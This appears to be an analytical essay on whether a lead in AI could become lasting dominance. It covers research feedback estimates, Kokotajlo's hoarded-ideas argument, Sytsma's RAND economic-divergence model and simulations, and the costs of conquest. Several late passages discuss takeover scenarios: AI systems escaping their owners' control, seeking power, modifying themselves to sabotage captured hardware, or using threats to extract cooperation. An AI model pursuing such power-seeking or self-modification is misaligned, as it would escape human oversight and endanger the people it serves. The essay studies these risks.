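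Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research. In their baseline model, the two were substitutes. A second model accounted for the growing size of the most advanced systems, since a fixed stock of chips allows fewer experiments at that scale as the systems grow. In that model, they were complements. The results therefore neither confirm the objection nor rule it out.

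Forethought's follow-up takes a middle position. It assumes that research labour and computing power each account for half of software progress, which reduces a 900-fold increase in labour to a 15-fold increase in speed. It also cites interviews in which AI researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. If computing power were a strict bottleneck, they would progress 90% more slowly, so their answers are evidence that it isn't. But the answers are guesses about a tenfold change, and full automation would change the ratio of labour to chips by a factor of hundreds.

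*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that abundant labour would also make experiments more useful, since AI systems could put an enormous amount of thought into designing and analysing each one. That is plausible for wasteful experiments, but more thought doesn't help much with a question that requires a full-sized training run to answer.

People could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Efficiency gains provide more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the share that humans must do. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest had to wait for them, research could never go more than ten times as fast. A company could have vast numbers of cheap AI researchers and still get little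 from them until they learned the remaining tasks.

### Evidence from 2026

The clearest test so far comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the numbers of chips and human researchers stopped growing. The answer depends on three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI systems, and how much better AI systems add to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1.

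In recent years, research effort at leading companies has roughly tripled annually, and so has algorithmic efficiency, so the first quantity is about 1. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. To sustain the loop, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a seven-point improvement less than doubles research effort, and the product of the three quantities is about 0.6.

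The gain per point has been rising, so the paper does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But a company might be overestimating its returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than algorithmic efficiency, each unit of effort is producing less and the 15% threshold is too low.

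Other evidence shows that AI has already sped up research considerably. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence behind it, and METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. If both estimates are right, AI raised the pace of improvement from 1.2 times the old rate to twice the old rate, a gain of two thirds.

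Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the doubling understates the effect on research work. AI progress also depends on chips and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly provide, and the easiest ideas come first. To double overall progress, AI must therefore make the research itself far more than twice as fast. Kwa (2026) estimates the effect on researchers from how much code Anthropic's staff merged. They merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In every model Kwa tried, researchers had more than doubled their output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

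These findings are compatible with a feedback product of 0.6. A tool can double the pace of research without causing any further acceleration. Anthropic was also buying more chips throughout the period, whereas the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds chips constant. An argument against Linch is that steep diminishing returns imply both that AI has done more for research than the headline shows and that the next doubling will be harder to get.

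A loop that did become self-sustaining might stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress. Software that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most become twice as efficient. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at work that brings revenue or political power. A company could then have a growing lead in AI research but only a modest one elsewhere.

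### Hoarded ideas

An intelligence explosion can widen the leader's advantage in ability without lengthening its lead in time. A rival that follows the same accelerating path one year later stays one year behind, however wide the gap in ability becomes. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo at first overlooked this distinction and later corrected his argument.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) assumes that AI progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution but go ten to 100 times faster, with many projects taking part. Kokotajlo argues that one project could get far ahead in such a world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. The usual view was that it would have to, and that no project would. In his model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use its own hoarded ideas and all published ones,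 and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore discovers slightly more than its closest rival, and its lead in ideas grows.

For this to work, the leader has to keep its secrets and stay funded. Kokotajlo thought that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also expected investors, parent companies or governments to support a project that sold little, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind through years of losses. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought a single company would leak less than a whole economy.

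In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says his earlier argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas its rival lacks. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and is only 0.3 years behind. The leader would then need a lead of 900 ideas to remain three years ahead.

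How the lead changes depends on how much each project keeps to itself. If every project hoards everything, the leader's faster discovery exactly offsets the faster pace of progress, and its lead measured in time stays the same. For instance, if the leader starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100, and both double their stock every year, they will have 1,600 and 800 after three years. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car remains three seconds behind.

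Public ideas break this balance. Kokotajlo likens them to a strong wind pushing both cars. If 90% of the leader's 300 new ideas a year are public, both projects get those 270, and the leader finds another 30 by itself. If the follower finds 27 privately, the gap grows by three ideas a year. It goes from 90 to 93 ideas in the first year, and the follower can cover 93 ideas in 0.31 years. Even if the follower never discovered anything itself, the gap would grow by only 30 ideas a year, and the leader would need 24 years to regain a three-year lead.

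Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that fast, widely shared progress makes dominance less likely. A commenter replied that hoarding would get easier if leaks didn't speed up along with research. He agreed that this would help the leader but doubted it would be enough. He listed other advantages that might lengthen a lead, including lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, attracting talent and investment, and collecting data from a growing number of users.

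Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. When he claimed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would suffice, he was already assuming that the time needed shrinks as progress speeds up. If dominance depends on the gap in ideas, the hoarding leader in the first example becomes more dangerous even though its lead in time never changes. The correction therefore refutes the claim that hoarding lengthens a lead in time, but it doesn't show that a constant lead in time is harmless.

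### What must hold for the default condition

Ordinary competition could make a front-runner dominant by making its rivals fall further behind in time, or by making a short lead worth much more. A follower falls further behind in time if it passes through levels of ability more slowly than the leader did. Let v be the follower's speed through each level divided by the leader's speed when it passed through that level. The follower's lag then changes by 1 − v years every year. If v is 1.5, the lag shrinks by half a year annually. If v is two thirds, it grows by four months annually, and a six-week lag becomes a six-month lag in about 14 months.

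Published methods, rented models and the knowledge of what works all tend to raise v above 1. For v to stay below 1, the leader's private advantages in chips, staff and AI researchers would have to outweigh everything its rivals learn from it. There was little sign of this in late 2026, when first place changed repeatedly. A lag that kept growing through several of the follower's releases would be evidence of a change.

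The second route requires the leader to get a large jump in the pace of research before its rivals do. Suppose a company fully automates its research six weeks before its closest rival. If its progress becomes three times as fast, it makes 18 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate before the rival automates too. If it becomes ten times as fast, it makes 60 weeks' worth. This initial jump alone would widen the lead, even if research returns were too low for a self-sustaining explosion. But the company must keep the new methods private for those six weeks, have enough chips for its experiments, and find it more profitable to use its AI for research than to rent it out.

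It is hard to tell from present spending whether the leader would find research more profitable. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers still fund most of their work with outside investment rather than revenue, so their budgets partly reflect investors' hopes of future dominance. The growth in OpenAI's internal use of AI may be an early sign that research is becoming the more profitable use, or it may show only that investors are willing to pay for it.

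A default singleton is therefore most plausible if research returns rise sharply while diffusion slows down. If returns were high but diffusion was fast, every leading developer would become powerful at about the same time. The leader would be a few months ahead in a technology improving at its usual pace if diffusion was slow and returns were low. As of late 2026, returns were rising but below the self-sustaining level, and diffusion was fast enough to keep the leading companies within weeks of each other.

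## Calculating when economic feedback makes a lead permanent

A country can pull ahead of a rival with almost equally good AI if it uses its AI more widely and spends the proceeds on more chips. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, works out when this would happen. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's gap until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The term adapts Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but concerns income.

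Sytsma's newsletter summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match the best American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. That narrowed the gap in model quality, but it didn't give China more data centres or make its businesses use AI more. Countries that buy the same models can differ widely in how much they use them. Anthropic (2025) found that AI use rises strongly with national income, and that people in Singapore used AI 4.6 times as much as would be expected from the country's population.

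### The equations

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It tracks the gaps between them in four quantities. Technology (x) is how effective each side's AI systems are, deployment (z) is how much work they do across the economy, hardware (h) is the infrastructure available to run them, and income (y) is output per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a threefold advantage becomes ninefold.

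Writing Δ for a gap and a prime for its change per year, the equations are:

Δx′ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth; negative if diffusion closes it, positive in an intelligence explosion | −0.30 to 0.50 |
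| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much running AI at scale improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The technology equation uses "min" because a country learns only from AI that it actually runs. If its planned deployment is further ahead than its hardware, only the hardware gap counts. The "max" term is zero while hardware is plentiful, and it reduces deployment when deployment exceeds the available hardware.

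Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, capital grows in proportion and the income gap is Δy = Δx + Δz. If they respond slowly, the income gap takes years to reach that size. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz in this sum.

### Two ways to diverge without an intelligence explosion

Once the head starts end, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and only the feedback remains. Suppose that λx, λz and λh are all negative, so each gap would close if the others didn't support it. With plentiful hardware, the first two equations become:

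Δx′ = λx·Δx + β·Δz

Δz′ = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

The technology gap widens if Δz/Δx is greater than −λx/β, because deployment then adds more to the technology gap than diffusion removes. The deployment gap widens if Δz/Δx is less than ρ/(−λz). Both can widen together only if some ratio satisfies both requirements, which means that −λx/β must be less than ρ/(−λz). Multiplying out gives

β·ρ > λx·λz.

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Wide use improves AI, and better AI is used more widely. If the left side is larger, the gaps grow even though technology keeps spreading to the follower.

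With scarce hardware, the country learns only from what its hardware can run, and the income gap is Δx + Δh. Substituting this into the hardware equation gives:

Δx′ = λx·Δx + β·Δh

Δh′ = μ·Δx + (λh + μ)·Δh

These have the same form as the previous pair, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. As long as λh + μ is negative, which the sampled ranges ensure, the condition for divergence is therefore

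β·μ > λx·(λh + μ).

Here the leader spends its higher income on hardware to run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect its lead, because the follower has less income to buy chips.

If λx is positive, both right-hand sides are negative or zero, so the gaps diverge however weak the other feedback is. Slow investment does not change the condition for plentiful hardware. When hardware is scarce, the second inequality is still sufficient for divergence under slow investment, but the gap takes longer to open.

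Neither inequality contains φ, ξ or ψ. In this model, the threshold therefore determines whether a lead eventually grows without limit or disappears, regardless of the lead's initial size. This follows from Sytsma's assumption that the strengths of all the feedbacks stay constant as the gaps change.

### Three worked cases

Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases. In each of the three below, λx, λz and λh all have the same value.

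| Case | λx, λz, λh | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625, converges | 0.0005 < 0.06, converges |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225, diverges | 0.01 < 0.015, converges |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04, diverges | 0.09 > 0.02, diverges |

In the "stable gap" case, whether the gaps grow or close depends on how much hardware is available. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is more than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the gaps eventually grow by about 13% a year. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is less than 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015, so the gaps close.

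But the plentiful phase can't last. While it continues, the deployment gap moves towards more than three times the hardware gap, so deployment soon reaches the hardware limit. The gaps then start to close, but eventually by only about 2% a year, so they take roughly 32 years to halve. A follower country would still be well behind a generation later, even though it was in theory catching up.

People who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies have the scaling wall in mind. In this case, knowledge diffuses quickly, and neither wider use nor higher income helps the leader much. The gaps halve every three to four years with or without a hardware shortage.

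Diffusion is almost as fast in the flywheel case, but the leader still pulls away because its AI improves so much with use. A hardware shortage slows the gaps' growth from 70% a year to about 15%. This case supports Sytsma's claim that a decisive economic advantage doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it needs values of β and ρ near the top of their ranges, and nobody has measured either.

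### The simulations

To see how often the gaps diverge, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing values independently from the ranges above, with every value in a range equally likely. The head start measures how long outside advantages keep pushing the leader ahead, which is different from a clock-time lead. It lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and each length had 500 runs with fast investment and 500 with slow investment. At the strongest setting, a 24-month head start would make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

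| Head start | Converged (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converged regardless of the head start, as the inequalities predict. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap by year 20 more common because the leader started closer to it.

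If the leader and follower start out equal, the leader's economy must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to be 100 times as large after 20 years. At the highest value of μ, the leader would then spend ten times the follower's entire national income on hardware every year. For comparison, in another RAND simulation, an economy using AI agents would be nearly four times as large by 2045 as one that used AI only as a tool.

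In total, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap, and λx was positive in 1,942 (96%) of them. Of the rest, 80 reached the gap by reinvesting income in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to reach it was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

The flywheel does poorly even though its inequality is easy to satisfy. In the sample without an intelligence explosion, λx·λz can be at most 0.30 × 0.36 = 0.108. If β and ρ are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, their product exceeds 0.108 about 65% of the time. The hard part is keeping hardware plentiful. As in the "stable gap" case, a successful flywheel uses up its spare hardware, and from then on the lead depends on how much income the leader reinvests.

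### Why the shares are not probabilities

The share of divergent runs mostly reflects where Sytsma set the ends of the range for λx, so these results do not mean there is a 50% chance of extreme dominance. Because the range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, 62.5% of the draws are positive. Each of these runs starts with a technology gap that feeds itself, and all of them must diverge.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, meaning a self-reinforcing technology gap, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, 82 did (5–6%). Someone who gave a self-reinforcing technology gap only a 10% chance but accepted all the other ranges would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time.

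Many of the runs that count as divergent also produce only small gaps. Among those that stayed below a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's, and countries live with much larger income differences now. These runs meet the mathematical condition for a decisive economic advantage because their gaps would keep growing if nothing changed. But they don't obviously meet the verbal definition, which requires that the follower can no longer restore the balance. A follower with 77% of the leader's income still has plenty of ways to respond.

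#### How self-reinforcing is technology?

Sytsma bases the upper limit for λx on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Eth and Davidson estimate the returns to AI research. Software efficiency doubles about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research quadruples this rate, that only the leader has automated research, that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage remains after diffusion. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

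The two fractions are rough guesses, though Sytsma cites evidence that algorithms account for around half of AI progress. Another problem is that the calculation gives the speed at which the leader's technology pulls away from the follower's, whereas λx is that speed per unit of existing gap. These are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. At smaller gaps, a λx of 0.5 produces slower divergence than the estimate implies, and at larger gaps, faster.

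λx was probably negative in 2026. If technology improves in the same way in both countries, a lead grows on its own only when better technology raises the percentage rate of progress. That requires self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to outweigh diffusion. Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback product at 0.6, below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. An early switch to automated research could still put one country far ahead, but in Sytsma's model that lead is part of the temporary head start φ.

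At the other end of the range, diffusion may be faster than Sytsma allows. A λx of −0.30 closes about a quarter of the technology gap in a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development in which the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion alone, or more than 70% in a year if the leader stands still. At that rate, even the "stable gap" case with plentiful hardware would converge. But Gan's figure is no better measured than Sytsma's, because Gan chose it to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind takes a year to catch a leader that has stopped. The two models also measure technology on different scales.

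There are economic reasons to expect AI capabilities to spread quickly. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once somebody has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads. This helps a follower reach the leader's old position, but it doesn't by itself close the gap if the leader has since advanced.

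Sytsma also acknowledges that followers might catch up faster as they fall further behind, since they would have more to copy. If so, a gap that grows without limit in the present model might level off at a very large size.

#### Evidence for the economic loops

The model's structure is better supported than its numbers. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar loops, in which more capable AI raises output and some of that output pays for more chips and data. The output can be that of a whole economy or the revenue of one company, and they think the company loop is already under way. In their equations, the strengths of the technological and economic loops add up, so together the loops can accelerate progress even if no single loop could. They don't estimate the total, because it depends on five further quantities, including how much AI capabilities raise output. They also expect the larger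 economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly find that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns to research. In one simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produced explosive growth within six years.

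Both papers concern how fast AI or the economy grows, whereas Sytsma's concerns the gap between two economies. The difference matters because the follower has the same feedback loops. If its AI also raises income that it can spend on chips, strong feedback speeds up both sides, and the leader benefits more only because it has more to reinvest. Sytsma assumes this in the model by applying the same coefficients to the whole gap. A follower that saved a larger share of its income, or built data centres more cheaply, would do better than the model predicts. Sytsma notes in the summary that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage even without the best AI models.

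### If AI cannot fully replace labour

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of human workers never holds the economy back. Effective labour per person is then 1 + ηa, where a is the amount of AI labour per person and η is its productivity relative to a human's. In the simulations, η goes as high as 16, on the reasoning that an AI system can work about four times as many hours as a person and might be four times as efficient.

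This is a reasonable way to study what would happen if AI could do all economically valuable work. In a review of the economics of such systems, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, even without automated research. But the assumption rules out the possibility that some work might still need people, which is the main reason to doubt that an AI lead would turn into a huge economic lead.

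*Decisive Economic Advantage* has an appendix that relaxes the assumption. It uses a standard formula in which σ measures how easily AI and human labour replace each other. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises effective labour by

(ηa)^ε / (1 + (ηa)^ε) per cent, where ε = (σ − 1)/σ.

Sytsma concludes that people's importance weakens the feedback at first, but that this effect disappears as AI labour becomes abundant. This holds if σ is above 1. For example, if σ is 2 and there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, another 1% of AI labour raises effective labour by 0.91%. If σ is below 1, the effect grows instead. With σ at 0.5, the same 1% raises effective labour by only 0.01%, and the gain keeps shrinking as AI labour increases. The leader could then deploy far more AI than the follower and gain almost nothing from it. Its better technology would still help, because Sytsma assumes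 that technology makes human workers more productive too.

Economists disagree about which case is more realistic. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Jones and Tonetti in which a σ below 1 slows growth, because labour that improves slowly limits output. It also describes an opposing result from Davidson and colleagues that these bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over more tasks fast enough.

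*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking the AI's work as the task most likely to remain a bottleneck, and argues that human oversight would hold back growth even if it were only 1% of the work. As with human bottlenecks in research, if this 1% still took people as long as it does now, output per person could rise at most a hundredfold. A leader could then reach Sytsma's threshold only if the follower had gained nothing from AI.

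### What the model implies for the three conditions

In the model, neither side tries to dominate. Each reinvests a share of its income, and the gaps grow or shrink as a result. If λx were positive, or if ordinary investment were enough to satisfy one of the inequalities, a lead would grow by default and might eventually become large enough for its holder to dominate, which would be the default condition. Evidence from 2026 does not suggest that technology gaps were widening on their own, so the more relevant question is how much reinvestment would be needed when hardware is scarce.

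Solving the scarce-hardware inequality for μ gives the lowest rate of reinvestment at which the gaps diverge:

μ > λx·λh / (β − λx).

On Sytsma's scale, a μ of 0.003 means spending an extra 0.3% of national income a year on AI infrastructure, which is close to what the world was spending on cloud computing in 2025. A μ of 0.1 means spending an extra 10% a year, which Sytsma compares to a wartime mobilisation.

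The flywheel case diverges once reinvestment passes 3.6% of income, and the "stable gap" case once it passes 6.4%. Neither would diverge at the 2025 level of spending. If competition for profit pushed spending past those thresholds, the default condition could still arise. If only a government determined to get ahead would spend that much, these cases belong to the investment condition. A country just past the threshold would extend its lead very slowly, so it would have to spend considerably more to dominate within 20 years.

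In the scaling-wall case, the threshold is about 21% of income, twice the highest rate Sytsma considers. A backer then has no realistic chance of making its lead permanent by buying hardware, and the infeasible condition is more likely. It might still find a cheaper method, such as slowing the spread of its technology to the follower.

Even a growing lead isn't necessarily permanent. Sytsma writes that the state of competition can shift and that followers can contest an advantage. In the simulations, some follower policies brought divergent runs back to convergence. The model has only two sides and leaves out alliances, most trade, and the possibility of the leader losing control of its own AI. Countries that each lagged far behind might pool their incomes against the leader, and a leader that exported cheap AI services would raise its customers' incomes along with its own.

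Economic dominance would also not be enough to make a country a singleton, since a country can be a hundred times richer than another without being able to tax or disarm it. Sytsma takes no position on whether an economic advantage would become political or military power, which would depend on institutions, deterrence and what the leading country chose to do.

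## Judging whether a lead could become lasting control

The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies national security and AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave this example in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. North Korea can hold out largely because it has nuclear weapons. A follower might therefore stay independent even with the hundredfold income gaps in Sytsma's simulations. A lead in AI would become control only if it lasted long enough to overcome this kind of resistance and if conquest were worthwhile for the leader.

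### How long a lead must be

Kokotajlo argues from military history that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He measures this advantage in Elo ratings, which compare the strength of chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He points out that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that small, technologically advanced countries regularly defeated much larger empires.

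He then adjusts for speed. If the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress will take between 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) and 3 years. A project that far ahead should then be able to take over the world. Kokotajlo's later correction was about whether hoarding ideas would produce such a lead, not how long the lead would need to be.

The historical examples are better evidence about winning battles than about ruling, since being able to sink every older ship doesn't enable a country to govern a continent. Winter-Levy notes that the United States lost the wars in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite unquestionable technological superiority. Even with a 90% chance of winning each time, a conqueror who had to put down a series of revolts would probably have lost to one by the seventh. The colonial empires are better evidence about lasting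 control because they held territory for generations, but many of the peoples they conquered were much more than 30 years behind in weapons.

Nuclear weapons may also have ended the pattern. Thirty years of progress would probably not be enough for the United States of 2026 to conquer the world of 1996, because it would have to destroy Russia's thousands of nuclear warheads or stop them from arriving. According to Winter-Levy, American officials are discussing a missile defence system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and even that might block only an arsenal the size of North Korea's.

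The adjustment for speed has a different weakness. It assumes everything gets faster by the same factor. Suppose half of a 30-year military lead comes from inventing things and half from building them and learning to use them. If AI makes invention ten times as fast but only doubles the speed of the rest, the leader needs 15/10 + 15/2 = 9 years to get as far ahead. Making invention 100 times as fast reduces this only to about 7.7 years.

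Kokotajlo's own example also overstates the advantage of a lead. He imagines that a leading project's lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. In late 2026, the leading company's six-week lead would equal 30 years only if progress were 260 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The gap of three to ten months between the United States and China would require progress 36 to 120 times as fast.

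### What conquest costs

In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman treats conquest as an investment that competes with others. An agent attacks when it expects to gain more by seizing a rival's resources than by spending the same effort on trade and self-improvement. In simple notation, which is not his, conquest pays if

p·s·R > F + T + P.

Here p is the chance of success, R is the value of the rival's resources, and s is the share of those resources the winner could use. F is the cost of fighting, T is the value of the trade the attacker would lose, and P is the punishment it should expect from others.

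Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of defeating a rival whose resources are worth 100, and the war costs the attacker 30. If those resources survive the war intact, the attacker expects to gain 90 − 30 = 60. If the rival can make half of them useless before it loses, the expected gain falls to 15. Losing 20 in trade as well turns that gain into a loss of 5. Lost trade matters most in a world of a few large powers, where a would-be conqueror probably trades heavily with its target.

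Advanced AI would raise s, because a conqueror could run its own systems on captured computers and keep using captured algorithms once it could read them. But AI systems could also modify themselves or their hardware to stop working after a defeat. Hoffman thinks this could make conquest worthless except as a threat. The threat alone might benefit a strong AI, which could demand cooperation from weaker ones in return for leaving them alone.

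A negotiated surrender can be better than war for both sides. Suppose two powers have 100 units of resources between them, 30 of which belong to the weaker one, and a war would destroy 20. If the stronger power would win 90% of the time and take everything that was left, it can expect 72 from fighting and its rival can expect 8. Any agreement that leaves the weaker power with between 8 and 28 is then better for both than war. The weaker power gives up some of its resources without a fight, and the stronger one avoids most of the losses of conquest. Hoffman suggests that AI systems could make such agreements binding by changing their own goals, so that the winner would want to spend part of its resources on what the loser valued. If they could, a singleton could be created with less destruction than the history of human wars suggests.

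Other powers can make seizing resources by force less attractive by agreeing to punish anyone who does it. Hoffman points out that they have to act quickly. If recovering the resources takes time, an attacker can still win by taking enough at the start to hold off the response. Kokotajlo doubts that lagging projects would pool their AI research effectively, because this research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a coalition that did succeed would be another project that might itself gain a decisive advantage.

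The strongest AI is not necessarily the most dangerous, because it takes time to move resources from production to fighting. A weaker system that had specialised in conflict could defeat a much stronger one that had neglected its defences. Hoffman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. All the systems would be better off trading than arming, but the first to arm gains a large advantage. Each therefore has to devote some resources to defence, which slows the leader's growth but makes every system harder to conquer.

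### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union did, but never turned this lead into control of the world. By Kokotajlo's rule this isn't surprising, because four years at the pace of the 1940s is far less than 30. Wu also thinks the gap between the two countries was too small. Wu observes that chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb did not explode until July 1945. During a delay like that, rivals can make the same breakthrough. They only need to develop it far enough to resist, which usually takes less time than achieving dominance.

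According to Winter-Levy, American leaders also held back because they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and because they did not want to start another war or appear as the aggressor. We can't tell from the history whether these reasons mattered more than the small size of the American lead. If the lead was too small, a power with a larger one might use it, but if the leaders' scruples were decisive, much depends on whether an AI system, or the people directing it, would share them.

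Bostrom expects AI systems to be less restrained than human organisations. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Wu quotes, Bostrom attributes the organisations' restraint to "bounded utility functions, non-maximizing decision rules, confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems". An agent has a bounded utility function if there is a limit to how much it values any outcome. The United States was already rich and secure in 1945, so ruling the world might have added little that its leaders wanted. An agent with a non-maximising decision rule doesn't always choose the action with the best expected result. For example, it might never start a war, however good the odds.

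Of these restraints, the difficulty of coordination is the most likely to weaken. A president who wanted a preventive war in 1948 would have needed the support of generals, legislators and allies, while copies of one AI system might all pursue the same goal. Using such copies could also leave a human ruler with fewer people to persuade. Rules and limited ambitions are less certain to disappear, because developers can try to train AI systems to have them. Uncertainty would remain even for a very intelligent system, since it could not rehearse a surprise attack on a real opponent.

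The AI system itself, rather than its owner, might end up in control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a state racing to dominate others through AI could lose control of the system. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If the leading state did lose control of its AI, its government's scruples would offer little protection.

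### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works as long as a country hit by a nuclear attack can still answer with a devastating one. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, describes three ways to remove it. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop the surviving missiles.

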